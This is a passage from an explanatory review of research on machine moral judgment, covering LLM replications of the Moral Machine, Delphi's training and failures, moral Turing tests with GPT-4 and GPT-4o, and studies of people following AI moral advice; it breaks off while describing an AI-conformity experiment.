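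Oh and Demberg's figures suggest that the large Llama 3.1 did have real preferences on the two matters where people's preferences are strongest, but few elsewhere. They also selected dilemmas in which the two sides differed in only one respect, and checked whether the model's answers agreed across three wordings. Random guessing would produce inconsistent answers 75% of the time. The model's answers were inconsistent in 70% of dilemmas about men and women, which is close to guessing, but in only 22% of those about larger and smaller groups and 16% of those about humans and pets.

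*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), another replication, used the Moral Machine's original descriptions and didn't ask which case was better for autonomous driving. GPT-3.5 preferred to save the smaller group, the opposite of what Takemoto had found. The researchers suspect that their different instructions caused this, but they didn't test it. Anyone comparing a model's judgments with most people's first has to check that the model gives consistent answers when the question is worded differently.

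### Different standards for machines and people

Participants in the Moral Machine judged only what a driverless car should do. People may want something different from a human driver. If so, a machine that copied human conduct perfectly would still seem wrong to them.

Bertram Malle and colleagues tested this in 2015, in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* Participants read about a runaway train in a mine that was about to kill four miners. A repairman, or in another version a repair robot, could divert it onto a side track where it would kill one. People more strongly expected the robot than the man to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more if it did nothing. This may be because we forgive a man who can't bring himself to kill, but see no reason for a robot to hesitate. In a follow-up, people judged a robot with a humanlike appearance more as they would judge a person,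 so the standard may depend partly on what the machine looks like.

People also want different things from a driverless car depending on whether they will ride in it. In 2016 three of the Moral Machine's designers, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, published *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In their surveys, most people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, and wanted other people to buy them. But they preferred a car for themselves that always protected its passengers. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to sacrifice passengers in this way, and said they would be less willing to buy a driverless car under such a law.

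This could be selfishness, but it creates a problem for governments. If driverless cars are safer overall and the law puts buyers off, more people may die than if the cars had protected their owners. This also limits what we can learn from the Moral Machine, because its players judged the crashes as outside observers. Their weak preference for pedestrians over passengers might change if they imagined themselves in the car.

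After a crash, people tend to blame a machine more than a human driver for the same harm. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did this too. It built on an earlier experiment in which 325 Chinese participants read about a fatal crash in a semi-automated car. Participants who read that the driver had caused the crash rated the driver's blame at 7.42 out of 10 on average. Those who read that the automated system had caused it rated the blame of the system and its manufacturer at 7.92. GPT-4's ratings were 8.30 and 9.01, while GPT-3.5's did not differ significantly between the two cases.

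That experiment might have been in the models' training data, so Chu and colleagues wrote a new scenario. In it, a supermarket's delivery vehicle kills a pedestrian on the pavement after swerving to avoid a car that suddenly changed lanes. They gave the scenario to 259 Chinese participants and ran 117 conversations with each model about each version.

| Who judged | Blame for human driver (out of 10) | Blame for machine and manufacturer (out of 10) | Difference |
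|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 |

GPT-4 blamed the machine about as much as people did but blamed the human driver less, so the gap between the two was about twice as large for GPT-4 as for people. The difference looks even larger in standard deviations, with a gap of 3.05 for GPT-4 and 0.59 for people, but this is partly because GPT-4's answers varied so little from one conversation to the next.

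Chu and colleagues call this a bias but allow that it may be reasonable. People could be right to distrust a new technology, or to hold a machine to a higher standard because it doesn't get tired or drunk. Blaming machines harshly might also push companies to improve them. And the comparison isn't quite equal, because the questions covered "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together. Some of the extra blame probably belongs to the company for selling a faulty car, which is more than an unlucky driver has done.

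Another of their experiments supports this suspicion, at least for the models. It used accidents that were plainly bad luck, such as a tree falling in front of the car, and its questions were about the car alone. GPT-4 still rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally right than the human driver's. But it rated the car less responsible than the human driver in two of the four accidents, and GPT-3.5 did so in all four. The models' explanations were that a car has no intentions and that its developers share the responsibility. American participants in an earlier study of the same accidents held the driverless car more responsible than the human driver.

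So the models matched people on some judgments and contradicted them on closely related ones. The researchers cite this mixture and the results with the new scenario as evidence that GPT-4 wasn't simply repeating human opinions. It is hard to be sure, because a model could learn a general bias against driverless cars from news reports and apply it to a crash nobody had written about. Either way, an insurer who consulted GPT-4 about such a crash would not have received a neutral opinion.

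### What models believe about other countries

The Moral Machine's three clusters create a problem for anyone who sells the same machine around the world. Surveying every country is expensive, so a company might be tempted to ask a language model what people in each country value. Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari tested how well this works in *Moral stereotyping in large language models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026).

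*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study that used questionnaire answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The questions covered six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to predict how the average person in each country would answer on the same five-point scale. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

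The models overestimated the moral concerns people reported in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated them in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They overestimated care and authority especially in the West, and underestimated equality and purity in most countries. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

This failure differs from those in the driving dilemmas, where the researchers compared the models' own choices with people's. Here the models had to describe what other people think, which a model could do well even if its own answers were thoroughly Western.

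Language doesn't seem to explain the errors. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English isn't the main language, and questioned the models in the local languages, including Arabic and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western people. The researchers found the same pattern when they used a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries. Atari thinks the likely causes are the mostly Western training text and the later training that makes chatbots polite and inoffensive, which often depends on Western reviewers.

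Some of the gap could come from how people fill in questionnaires. In some countries people are more likely to agree with any statement they are given, and a model that didn't account for this would seem to underestimate their morality in general. That wouldn't easily explain why the models did worse on equality and purity than on other concerns. The human participants also answered online, so they may have been more educated and better connected than others in their countries. If that makes them more Western in outlook, the models' errors about the rest of the population could be even larger.

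Dolan gives the example of a mental health chatbot that puts personal boundaries above family loyalty when advising someone in East Asia. A care robot could make a similar mistake. Suppose a patient in a Moroccan hospital refuses to be washed by a robot because she finds the idea degrading. If the robot relies on a model that underestimates how much people there care about purity, it may treat her refusal as a whim and keep trying to persuade her.

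## Delphi: a program trained on ordinary people's moral judgments

The language models in the driving experiments picked up their moral preferences from general text, but researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained a program, Delphi, directly on people's moral judgments. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the program, which anyone could try online. A user types a short description of an act and gets a brief verdict, such as "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

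Jiang and colleagues had two reasons not to build Delphi by writing moral rules into it. Rules conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and programs are bad at working out which rule should take priority. Somebody also has to choose the rules, and the researchers didn't think scientists should impose their own. They wanted a model to find patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases, much as the philosopher John Rawls had proposed in 1951. But Rawls had in mind the considered judgments of competent judges, and Delphi's training data are closer to moral intuitions.

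### What Delphi learned from

The data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, consist of 1.7 million examples from existing collections. About 87% come from Social Chemistry, whose everyday situations were taken from sources such as the advice column Dear Abby and "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Crowdworkers, who are paid to do short online tasks, wrote rules of thumb about these situations, for example that it's rude to run a blender at five in the morning.

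Most of the 1.7 million examples are variations on a much smaller set of rules. The researchers turned Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules of thumb into about 1.45 million examples, or roughly five per rule, by adding details of the situation, rephrasing statements as questions and reversing some of the rules.

The smaller collections include short stories in which a character acts well or badly, and social media posts that crowdworkers labelled for offensiveness. The researchers added the posts to counter racism and sexism. Another collection deliberately leaves out divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment, so a model can match all its labels and still be useless on hard cases.

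Delphi answers in two main formats. In the free-form format, it judges an act as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and adds a few words such as "it's rude". In the yes/no format, it agrees or disagrees with a statement such as "women cannot be scientists". To make yes/no examples, the researchers took a rule such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and had a program produce the opposite, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". Delphi learned to agree with the original rule and disagree with its opposite.

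The researchers started with an 11-billion-parameter language model that had some training on common-sense questions, because moral verdicts often depend on ordinary facts. For example, a model needs some information about electricity to identify what is wrong with asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin.

### How often Delphi agreed with people

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, compared Delphi with OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. They tested all the models on Norm Bank examples that weren't in Delphi's training data. Before testing some versions of GPT-3, they gave them a few sample questions with answers.

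| Model | Sample answers shown | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | None | 92.8% |
| GPT-3 | None | 60.2% |
| GPT-3 | 3 | 75.2% |
| GPT-3 | 30 | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 | None | 79.5% |

Delphi's score is the average of 91.2% for free-form answers and 94.3% for yes/no answers. The researchers took 1,000 examples in each format, asked three crowdworkers whether each of Delphi's worded verdicts was plausible, and used the majority answer. A verdict could therefore pass even if it differed a little from the original label.

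On a stricter measure, Delphi picked the same category as people (good, bad or discretionary) 80.4% of the time. The figure rises to 93.5% if "good" and "discretionary" count as the same answer. Merging them is fair for an act like eating an apple, which could be either. But if Delphi labels visiting a sick father discretionary when people call it good, its answer still counts as correct. The yes/no test is also fairly easy. Guessing would be right half the time, and it takes little moral insight to tell that protecting people's feelings is kind rather than rude.

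The comparison with GPT-3 also needs care, because its score of 60.2% came from a different method, in which the researchers checked which category the model treated as most probable. By this method, GPT-3 did worse on free-form questions than a program that always gave the most common answer (52.3% against 66.1%). Adding thirty sample answers raised its overall score to 82.8%. That few answers can show a model what sort of reply the researchers want, but can't teach it much about right and wrong. So Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that models like GPT-3 learn only minimal moral knowledge from ordinary training seems too strong.

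Delphi also had an advantage because the test questions came from the same collections as its training data, so it could learn the labellers' habits. The researchers partly dealt with this by writing 259 new situations of varying complexity. Delphi got 88.7% of them right, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3 after three sample answers and 72.6% after thirty. That is still a clear lead. The new situations also tested whether Delphi's verdict changed sensibly when the researchers added a phrase:

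| Act | Verdict | Added phrase | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a bear | It's wrong | to save a child | It's okay |
| Killing a bear | It's wrong | to please a child | It's wrong |
| Mowing the lawn late at night | It's rude | if you live in the middle of nowhere | It's okay |
| Ignoring my boss's phone call during working hours | It's wrong | if I'm in a meeting | It's okay |

The two verdicts about the bear are the most impressive, because both added phrases mention doing something for a child, so Delphi wasn't simply reacting to the word "child". According to Jiang and colleagues, added context always moved Delphi's verdicts in the same direction as people's, and the size of the change matched people's 74.5% of the time.

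### What the public found

Delphi's website received more than four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors quickly got Delphi to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. The website added a disclaimer within days and soon required people to tick three boxes before asking anything.

The added phrases that made Delphi look perceptive could also make it give bad verdicts. It called "performing genocide" "wrong", but "okay" when "if it creates jobs" was added. Jiang and colleagues think this happens because such phrases usually accompany good actions. Delphi called torturing a cat "in secret" cruel, but torturing one "if others don't see it" okay. Changing a number could also change the verdict. Practising the drums was okay at 12:15 and rude at 12:30. Spending $15 million on Christmas presents for your own children was okay, but spending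 $15 billion was wasteful. Carnegie Council suggested, based on this example, that Delphi's opinions might seem to favour the rich.

Some failures involved law or culture. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers admitting that Delphi struggled with illegal acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. Delphi did distinguish between some cultures, classing a greeting kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it classed eating with the left hand as normal in India, where people consider it unclean.

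People make moral mistakes too, but hardly anyone who thinks genocide is wrong would change their mind on hearing that it created jobs. Delphi seems to have learned which phrases usually go with which verdicts without learning why genocide is wrong. It can still have a high average score, because questions about everyday life rarely combine an atrocity with a supposed benefit.

To measure bias, the researchers combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people. This gave 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi answered 1.3% of them wrongly, and about 6% of those concerning rich, poor, homeless and other socioeconomic groups. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. They suggest that the original wording led Delphi to describe the world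 as it is, in which poor people often can't exercise their rights. If so, users couldn't tell whether a given "yes" or "no" was about what happens or what ought to happen.

### How the researchers changed it

For an improved version, Delphi+, the researchers selected about 78,000 queries from the website, deliberately including many about race, gender or other social identities. At least three crowdworkers checked each of Delphi's verdicts and corrected the ones they thought wrong. Training on the corrections cut the error rate on the human rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%, and Delphi+ did about as well as Delphi on the Norm Bank.

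Jiang and colleagues later went further and combined Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing and causing pain. One test case was "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi alone had classed as neutral. The combined system, DelphiHYBRID, works in four steps:

1. It rewords the description and breaks it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
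2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and part, along with the verdicts that follow from Gert's rules.
3. It looks for contradictions and decides which verdicts to keep. Keeping Delphi's verdict on the full description earns 3 points, and keeping a verdict on a part or from a rule earns 1. The system earns another point for each contradiction it removes by dropping a verdict.
4. The remaining verdicts vote.

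Under this scoring, the system drops Delphi's verdict on the full description if it contradicts more than three of the remaining verdicts. In the genocide example, the final answer was negative, as were most of the other verdicts. The system improved accuracy by 3.7% on difficult queries from the public and lowered it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. It also makes mistakes easier to trace, because a person can see which verdicts it counted and which it dropped.

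The researchers had chosen examples over rules partly to keep their own values out of the system, but now they had to pick a set of rules and decide how much weight to give it. They present Gert's rules as a demonstration and don't endorse them. Still, Rawls himself later argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", with common opinion shaping principles of justice and also being corrected by them. Correcting common opinion seems to require taking a moral position.

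### Does predicting opinion amount to prescribing it?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that models like Delphi would be unsafe however accurate they became. Their main objection is that Delphi turns descriptions of opinion into prescriptions. Its training data support statements like "Most of our labellers think it's rude to ignore a friend's call", which can be true even if ignoring the call is fine. But Delphi outputs "It's rude", which is a moral judgment about how to behave.

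Averaging people's judgments also treats the most common view as the correct one. Anyone can check a crowd's average guess of an ox's weight by weighing the ox, but Talat and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat morality the same way. They point out that prejudice against Roma is a majority view in some parts of Europe, so a model trained on judgments from those places could learn it. Many people once defended slavery too. Societies revise such views through argument, but nobody can argue with Delphi, and no one is clearly responsible for its verdicts. The crowdworkers who made the original judgments have no control over how the model uses them.

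The labellers weren't a fair sample either. Where the original collections give details, most labellers were white and American. The situations came largely from Reddit, and Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone knows what a representative sample of moral situations would look like. Jiang and colleagues now accept much of this. They describe the labellers as mainly educated, white and living in the United States, and say Delphi predicts the judgments of American participants. Even that description may be too broad, since Americans who do paid tasks online aren't typical of the country.

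Some of the labels aren't moral judgments. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk if you're allergic to soy is "it's bad", which is sensible health advice, but Talat and colleagues reasonably reply that drinking it isn't unethical. Jiang and colleagues included social conventions on purpose, citing psychologists who doubt there is a clear line between moral and conventional rules. That may justify including rude phone manners, but it doesn't explain why health advice is included.

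In a revised version of their preprint, with the philosopher Regina Rini as a co-author, Jiang and colleagues answer that people can report moral opinions without endorsing them. Social scientists have done so in the World Values Survey since 1981, without meaning to tell anyone what to believe. This is a fair point about the researchers' intentions, but the survey's readers can see how many people disagree, while a Delphi user sees only "it's wrong". An answer such as "about 70% of our American labellers would call this rude" would meet much of the objection. The researchers list teaching machines to express this spread of opinion as an open problem.

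The comparison with a survey also fails when another program acts on Delphi's output. In one of the researchers' own experiments, a language model wrote stories one sentence at a time, proposing five versions of each. Delphi scored the versions for moral acceptability, and the system generally kept the highest-scoring one. Readers rated these stories higher on qualities such as care and fairness than stories written without Delphi. But in that system, Delphi's predictions of what people would approve of worked as rules about what the story could contain, whatever Delphi's designers intended.

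Jiang and colleagues respond better to the charge that a model built from conflicting judgments must contradict itself. Moral philosophers usually start from conflicting intuitions, then revise both the intuitions and their principles until they fit together, so disagreement among the labellers is no reason to reject the data. But Delphi doesn't do this revision, as its designers admit.

Jiang and colleagues also suggest that if there are objective moral truths, averaging many people's judgments might bring us closer to them. That would work if people's errors cancelled out. But averaging can't remove a prejudice that most labellers share, which is why they want principles of justice to correct the results.

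Both sides agree that people shouldn't rely on Delphi for moral advice. The researchers call it an experiment and object to anyone treating it as a moral authority, but their warnings may do little to stop people if its answers sound right.

### Putting Delphi in a robot

In an experiment published in the journal Interaction Studies in February 2026, participants put moral questions to Delphi through either a humanlike robot or a web page. Both versions received high scores for moral competence and participants considered them trustworthy, so Delphi evidently didn't need a humanlike body to make a good impression.

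However, both versions fell short because they didn't justify their verdicts, and participants were hesitant about relying on such systems. You can find someone's answers sensible and still not want them to make your decisions, especially if they never explain themselves.

The participants who gave Delphi high scores for "moral competence" could observe only its moral performance, meaning whether it gave acceptable answers. Competence in the stricter sense means giving those answers because of the morally relevant considerations, which a verdict of two or three words can't show. The verdict on genocide and jobs suggests that Delphi often lacked such competence even when its answers were fine.

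The missing reasons would matter a great deal on a hospital ward. Suppose the widow refuses lunch and wants this kept private, and a care robot tells a nurse that it would be "wrong" to respect her wish. The nurse may agree, as most people might. But she needs to know whether the robot took into account the widow's talk with her doctor about the risks. If the robot says only "wrong", she can't check its reasoning or correct it.

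## Moral Turing tests: whether people accept a machine's moral reasoning

Delphi gave verdicts without reasons, but newer chatbots will write a paragraph of reasons for almost any verdict. To find out what people think of those reasons, researchers have mostly used versions of the moral Turing test, which Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed in 2000.

### The test and its critics

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge questions a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser suggested limiting the conversation to morality. Philosophers disagree about what makes an act right, but this test doesn't require them to settle the question, because the judge only has to decide which answers came from the machine.

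A machine could fail this test if its answers were always wiser than the person's, because judges would soon learn to spot it. The three philosophers therefore proposed a comparative version, in which judges say whose answers are more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, prefer this version for robots. A robot that nobody could tell from a person might be as fallible as a person, and we would like it to do better.

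Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object that the test rests on imitation. A care robot could learn what thoughtful moral talk sounds like, assure a judge that a patient's wishes come first, and then ignore a patient's wishes on the ward. Arnold and Scheutz would rather engineers built a system that explicitly represents the norms it decides by, so that people can verify how it will behave. A hospital could then check whether the robot ranks a patient's refusal above a nurse's instruction. The comparative version of the test avoids part of this objection because it doesn't reward a machine for copying human faults, but it still depends on the judges' impressions, and a machine can learn to make a good one.

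Gerdes and Øhrstrøm had already defended judging robots by their performance. They argue that we call a woman generous because she acts generously. Performance is all we have to go on when we judge people, so we shouldn't demand more of robots. They acknowledge that Aristotle distinguished being good from acting well, and that Kant thought a person's reasons mattered, but nobody can directly observe another person's character or reasons.

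This is a good answer to someone who would fail any machine for lacking a mind. It works less well against Arnold and Scheutz, because engineers can sometimes inspect a robot's workings, while nobody can inspect a neighbour's in the same way. But verification suits a robot with a written set of norms, which a language model doesn't contain, so some test of performance is hard to avoid for the machines that people now ask for moral advice.

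"Performance" usually means what somebody does over a long time, mostly when nobody is testing them. We think a woman is generous because we have seen her give things away, and her essay on generosity wouldn't have convinced us. But the experiments researchers have run all test a machine's stated moral reasoning, which is comparable to the essay.

### GPT-4 against students

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions of the test on GPT-4. They first asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why ten acts were or weren't wrong. Five were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five broke social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Two raters picked the best student answers. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first answer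 to each.

American adults then read the ten pairs of answers without being told that a computer had written any of them. For each pair they answered ten questions, such as which writer was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more, and they could say they had no preference. The paper's abstract reports 299 participants, the number who completed the survey, but the researchers excluded 13 for failing attention or comprehension checks and analysed responses from the other 286.

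A participant who chose GPT-4 in all ten pairs scored −10 on that question, and one who always chose the student scored +10. Averaged over the ten questions, the median score was −1.40. GPT-4's lead was widest on intelligence, with a median of −3, followed by rationality and agreement at −2. The median was −1 for virtue, fairness, trustworthiness and being a better person, and GPT-4 had no lead on compassion.

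Aharoni and colleagues correctly call the overall effect large (r = −0.64), but that statistic mainly reflects how consistently participants leaned towards GPT-4, not how far they leaned. Most participants favoured GPT-4 only slightly. Someone with a typical score might prefer GPT-4 in five pairs and the student in three or four.

The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Participants were right about 71% of the time on average, with accuracy ranging from 58% for answers about setting a fire to 82% for answers about trying on a shirt in a shop. The 80.1% reported in the paper is the share of participants who were right more than half the time. Before the reveal, only seven people had guessed that a machine was involved.

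GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test and failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that it may have failed because its answers were better, which is the problem the comparative version was meant to solve. One of their results counts against this explanation. Participants preferred GPT-4 more strongly for the moral offences than for the breaches of convention, but they identified it slightly less often for the moral offences (70% against 73%). If they had recognised GPT-4 by the quality of its answers, you would expect them to have identified it more often for the moral offences.

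When the researchers asked how the answers differed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324, even though the researchers had told GPT-4 to be brief.

### Style or substance

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply published in the same journal as the experiment, *Scientific Reports*, attributes the preference for GPT-4 to its style. This is plausible because the cases, such as an armed robbery, were easy to judge. In the example that Aharoni and colleagues print, the student writes that the robber hurt an innocent, hard-working man to feed an addiction. GPT-4 writes that the robber violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy", and also mentions the addiction. The two agree on the verdict and on much of the reasoning, so a reader who prefers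 one may well be responding to the wording.

But style and substance are hard to separate, as Aharoni and colleagues point out. "Personal autonomy" is a grand phrase, but it is also a moral idea that the student's answer lacks, and a reader could reasonably prefer the answer that names the right the robber violated. To separate the effects of style and substance, researchers would have to rewrite the students' reasons in GPT-4's prose and GPT-4's reasons in the students' prose.

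Garcia and colleagues tried half of this with an older model. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's answers to moral dilemmas to be shorter and contain typing errors. Readers then identified the source less than 60% of the time, down from 64%, and showed no preference for the machine in the hardest dilemmas. This seems to be only weak support for the style explanation. Readers' preference for davinci-002's original answers hadn't been statistically significant either, so the rewriting had little preference to remove.

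They also checked whether surface features predicted readers' opinions. In these experiments, length, typing errors and the use of "I" affected whether readers thought a person had written an answer, but had almost no detectable effect on whether they agreed with it.

### GPT-4o against a newspaper's ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist and is a more demanding comparison than undergraduates. The 900 American raters judged GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas from the column slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

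In an earlier comparison, from 2023, Christian Terwiesch and Lennart Meincke tested GPT-4 against the same column and found no significant difference in how useful people thought the advice was. The two results don't really conflict. If the machine's advantage is slight, a smaller study can easily miss it, and Dillion and colleagues also tested a newer model and asked different questions. In a later study by Meincke, Terwiesch and Gideon Nave, readers who saw no labels preferred GPT-4's advice only narrowly, which is consistent with a slight advantage.

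These dilemmas came from people with real problems, and many have no obvious answer, so they are a harder test than armed robbery. It is impressive that a model can compete with a professional on them. But the raters were reading about other people's problems and never learned how the advice worked out. A columnist also has to interest a newspaper's readers every week, which is a different task from giving the soundest advice. And the public's preference for a model's advice shows that the advice is ethically better only if the public is a good judge of ethics, which raises the separate dispute about whether ethicists' views deserve extra weight.

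### Agreeing with a machine without knowing it

Garcia and colleagues used 60 scenarios, some of which had no moral stakes. On those, readers agreed more with the human answers. In "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a trolley, they had no significant preference. In "personal" ones, such as pushing someone off a bridge, they agreed more with the machine's answers, though this was significant only for davinci-003, the newer of the two models. Overall, readers did not prefer the human answers.

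The researchers suggest that people facing a painful conflict value the machine's more deliberate reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that the machine gave the majority's verdict more consistently than people did. Davinci-003's verdicts hardly varied between runs, and in personal dilemmas it was even less willing than people to sacrifice someone. As with the seventy-thirty split over the refused lunch, a machine that always gives the majority's answer agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, whatever its reasons. Agreement with the verdict makes up half the score in Garcia and colleagues' measure, so this could account for some of the preference.

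When the researchers pooled the results for both models, they found that in all three kinds of scenario readers tended to agree less with answers they attributed to a machine. For davinci-003's answers to personal dilemmas alone, the difference was too small to be significant. So in the hard cases, readers tended to agree with the machine's answers and to think that people had written the answers they agreed with.

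Davinci-003 often repeated the question's wording, as in "it is not appropriate to…", and readers guessing whether an answer came from a machine took the word "appropriate" as a sign that it did. In the rewritten answers, they looked for words about costs and benefits, such as "save" and "sacrificing". Readers also tended to disagree with answers that mentioned deaths and lives saved, and to agree with answers that used the word "murder". Yet neither model endorsed sacrificing one person for several more often than people did, so the popular picture of machines as calculating didn't fit these two.

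### Why people don't want machines to decide

Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), asked people about machines that make decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People disliked the idea even when the decision turned out well, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. They objected less if the machine only advised a person, but Bigman and Gray found the aversion hard to eliminate. Many people evidently share the intuition behind Damasio's proposal, that something without feelings should not make moral decisions.

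Myers and Everett (2025) found that people trusted a moral adviser less when they thought it was an AI, even though the advice was identical. People also expected an AI to reason in a utilitarian way, by adding up good and bad outcomes, and they distrusted both human and AI advisers who reasoned that way.

A developer would have to deal with these complaints in different ways. People who expect a machine to be coldly utilitarian might change their minds after using one that isn't, but no record of sensible decisions will satisfy people who think that a moral decision requires a mind. A third complaint, which critics also made about Delphi, is that nobody is clearly responsible for a machine's decision. Some reluctance therefore seems sensible even if the machine decides well.

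### Checking compliance and making decisions

People seem more willing to let a machine enforce rules that humans have already made. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, call this moral compliance, as opposed to moral decision-making. In their first experiment, participants read about a shoe company that wanted to make its products ethically. Either an AI called Evalu8 or a human executive checked the factories, and the text mentioned that cutting corners could be profitable. Participants were slightly more inclined to buy the shoes when the AI checked the factories (4.88 versus 4.53 on a seven-point scale).

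A third experiment, about a bank, produced a bigger gap, with ratings of 5.24 for the AI and 4.21 for the human. Participants suspected the human of ulterior motives more than they suspected the AI (4.36 against 3.02), since a computer program doesn't benefit from a bonus, and this may explain the gap.

Nyilasy and colleagues then tested this explanation by telling some participants that the AI or the executive had put profit ahead of ethics in the past. They expected the AI's advantage to disappear. The information made people much less willing to buy in both cases, but the AI stayed about 0.3 points ahead. The researchers think people's suspicion of human motives is too strong for one sentence to remove, and participants did still suspect the human more. That may be right, but the evidence for the explanation remains mostly correlational.

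The last experiment compared the two roles directly. 302 Americans judged whether an AI or a man called Everett would produce more ethical results for a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. They answered on a slider, where 100 meant entirely the AI. The average was 46.89 when the company had already adopted outside standards and the AI or Everett only had to apply them. It was 34.47 when they had to work out what the standards should be.

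The difference between the roles is clear, though modest (0.34 standard deviations). The first average, 46.89, is close enough to 50 that the gap could be chance, so these participants were split between the AI and Everett. That result is more revealing than the abstract's conclusion that people rate AI above humans for compliance. Participants clearly favored the AI in the other experiments, but there its rival was usually an executive in a firm that tied executives' pay to profit. People may be less attracted to the AI than put off by an executive who is paid that way.

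Participants' explanations fit this. In the compliance version, 35% mentioned that an AI has no selfish motives, compared with 18% in the decision-making version. In the decision-making version, 52% said that moral questions need a human, compared with 33% in the compliance version.

The roles are also harder to separate than they sound. A hospital might have a care robot check that staff record every refused meal. It might then add a rule that staff must respect a lucid patient's refusal. Checking that rule means judging whether the widow who pushed her lunch away was lucid. If the robot judges that, it is making a moral decision, even though the task is called compliance checking. The robot's lack of ulterior motives won't help it much to judge lucidity, and the company that built it may have ulterior motives.

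### Following the advice anyway

People's stated distrust doesn't stop them from following a machine's advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people in Britain six everyday dilemmas. In one, you have promised to sell your laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 online. For each dilemma, GPT-4o had written advice for the selfish option and advice for the generous one. Each participant saw either only advice for the selfish options or only advice for the generous ones. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a doctorate in philosophy.

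Participants then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. The label made no significant difference to this gap, although participants rated the philosopher more reliable than ChatGPT. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, this is better evidence about the effect of labels than readers' guesses in Garcia and colleagues' experiments. People appear both to have a low opinion of machines as moral advisers and to be influenced by them.

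A machine may not have to prove itself useful to have this influence. Landes and colleagues had 490 people chat with "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either helpful or useless. The useless version told someone with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance, and participants gave it terrible ratings. But when it then offered them sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma they had answered earlier, they changed their answers about as much as people who had used the helpful version.

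The average change was 18.5 points out of 100. Some of that is probably noise, because people rarely put a slider in the same place twice, and the study had no group that answered twice without advice to measure this. Still, the answers moved in the direction of the advice, even though the adviser had a very poor record.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared a machine's influence with that of a crowd. They adapted Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people went along with a group that gave clearly wrong answers. In Russia, 165 participants answered 18 trolley-type dilemmas. One group answered alone. Another joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same answers and went against the usual moral view on 12 of the dilemmas. Two more groups heard the answers from what they thought was an AI, though a researcher was playing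 recordings in a robotic voice. In one of these groups the "AI" gave only its verdict, and in the other it added a sentence or two of moral philosophy.

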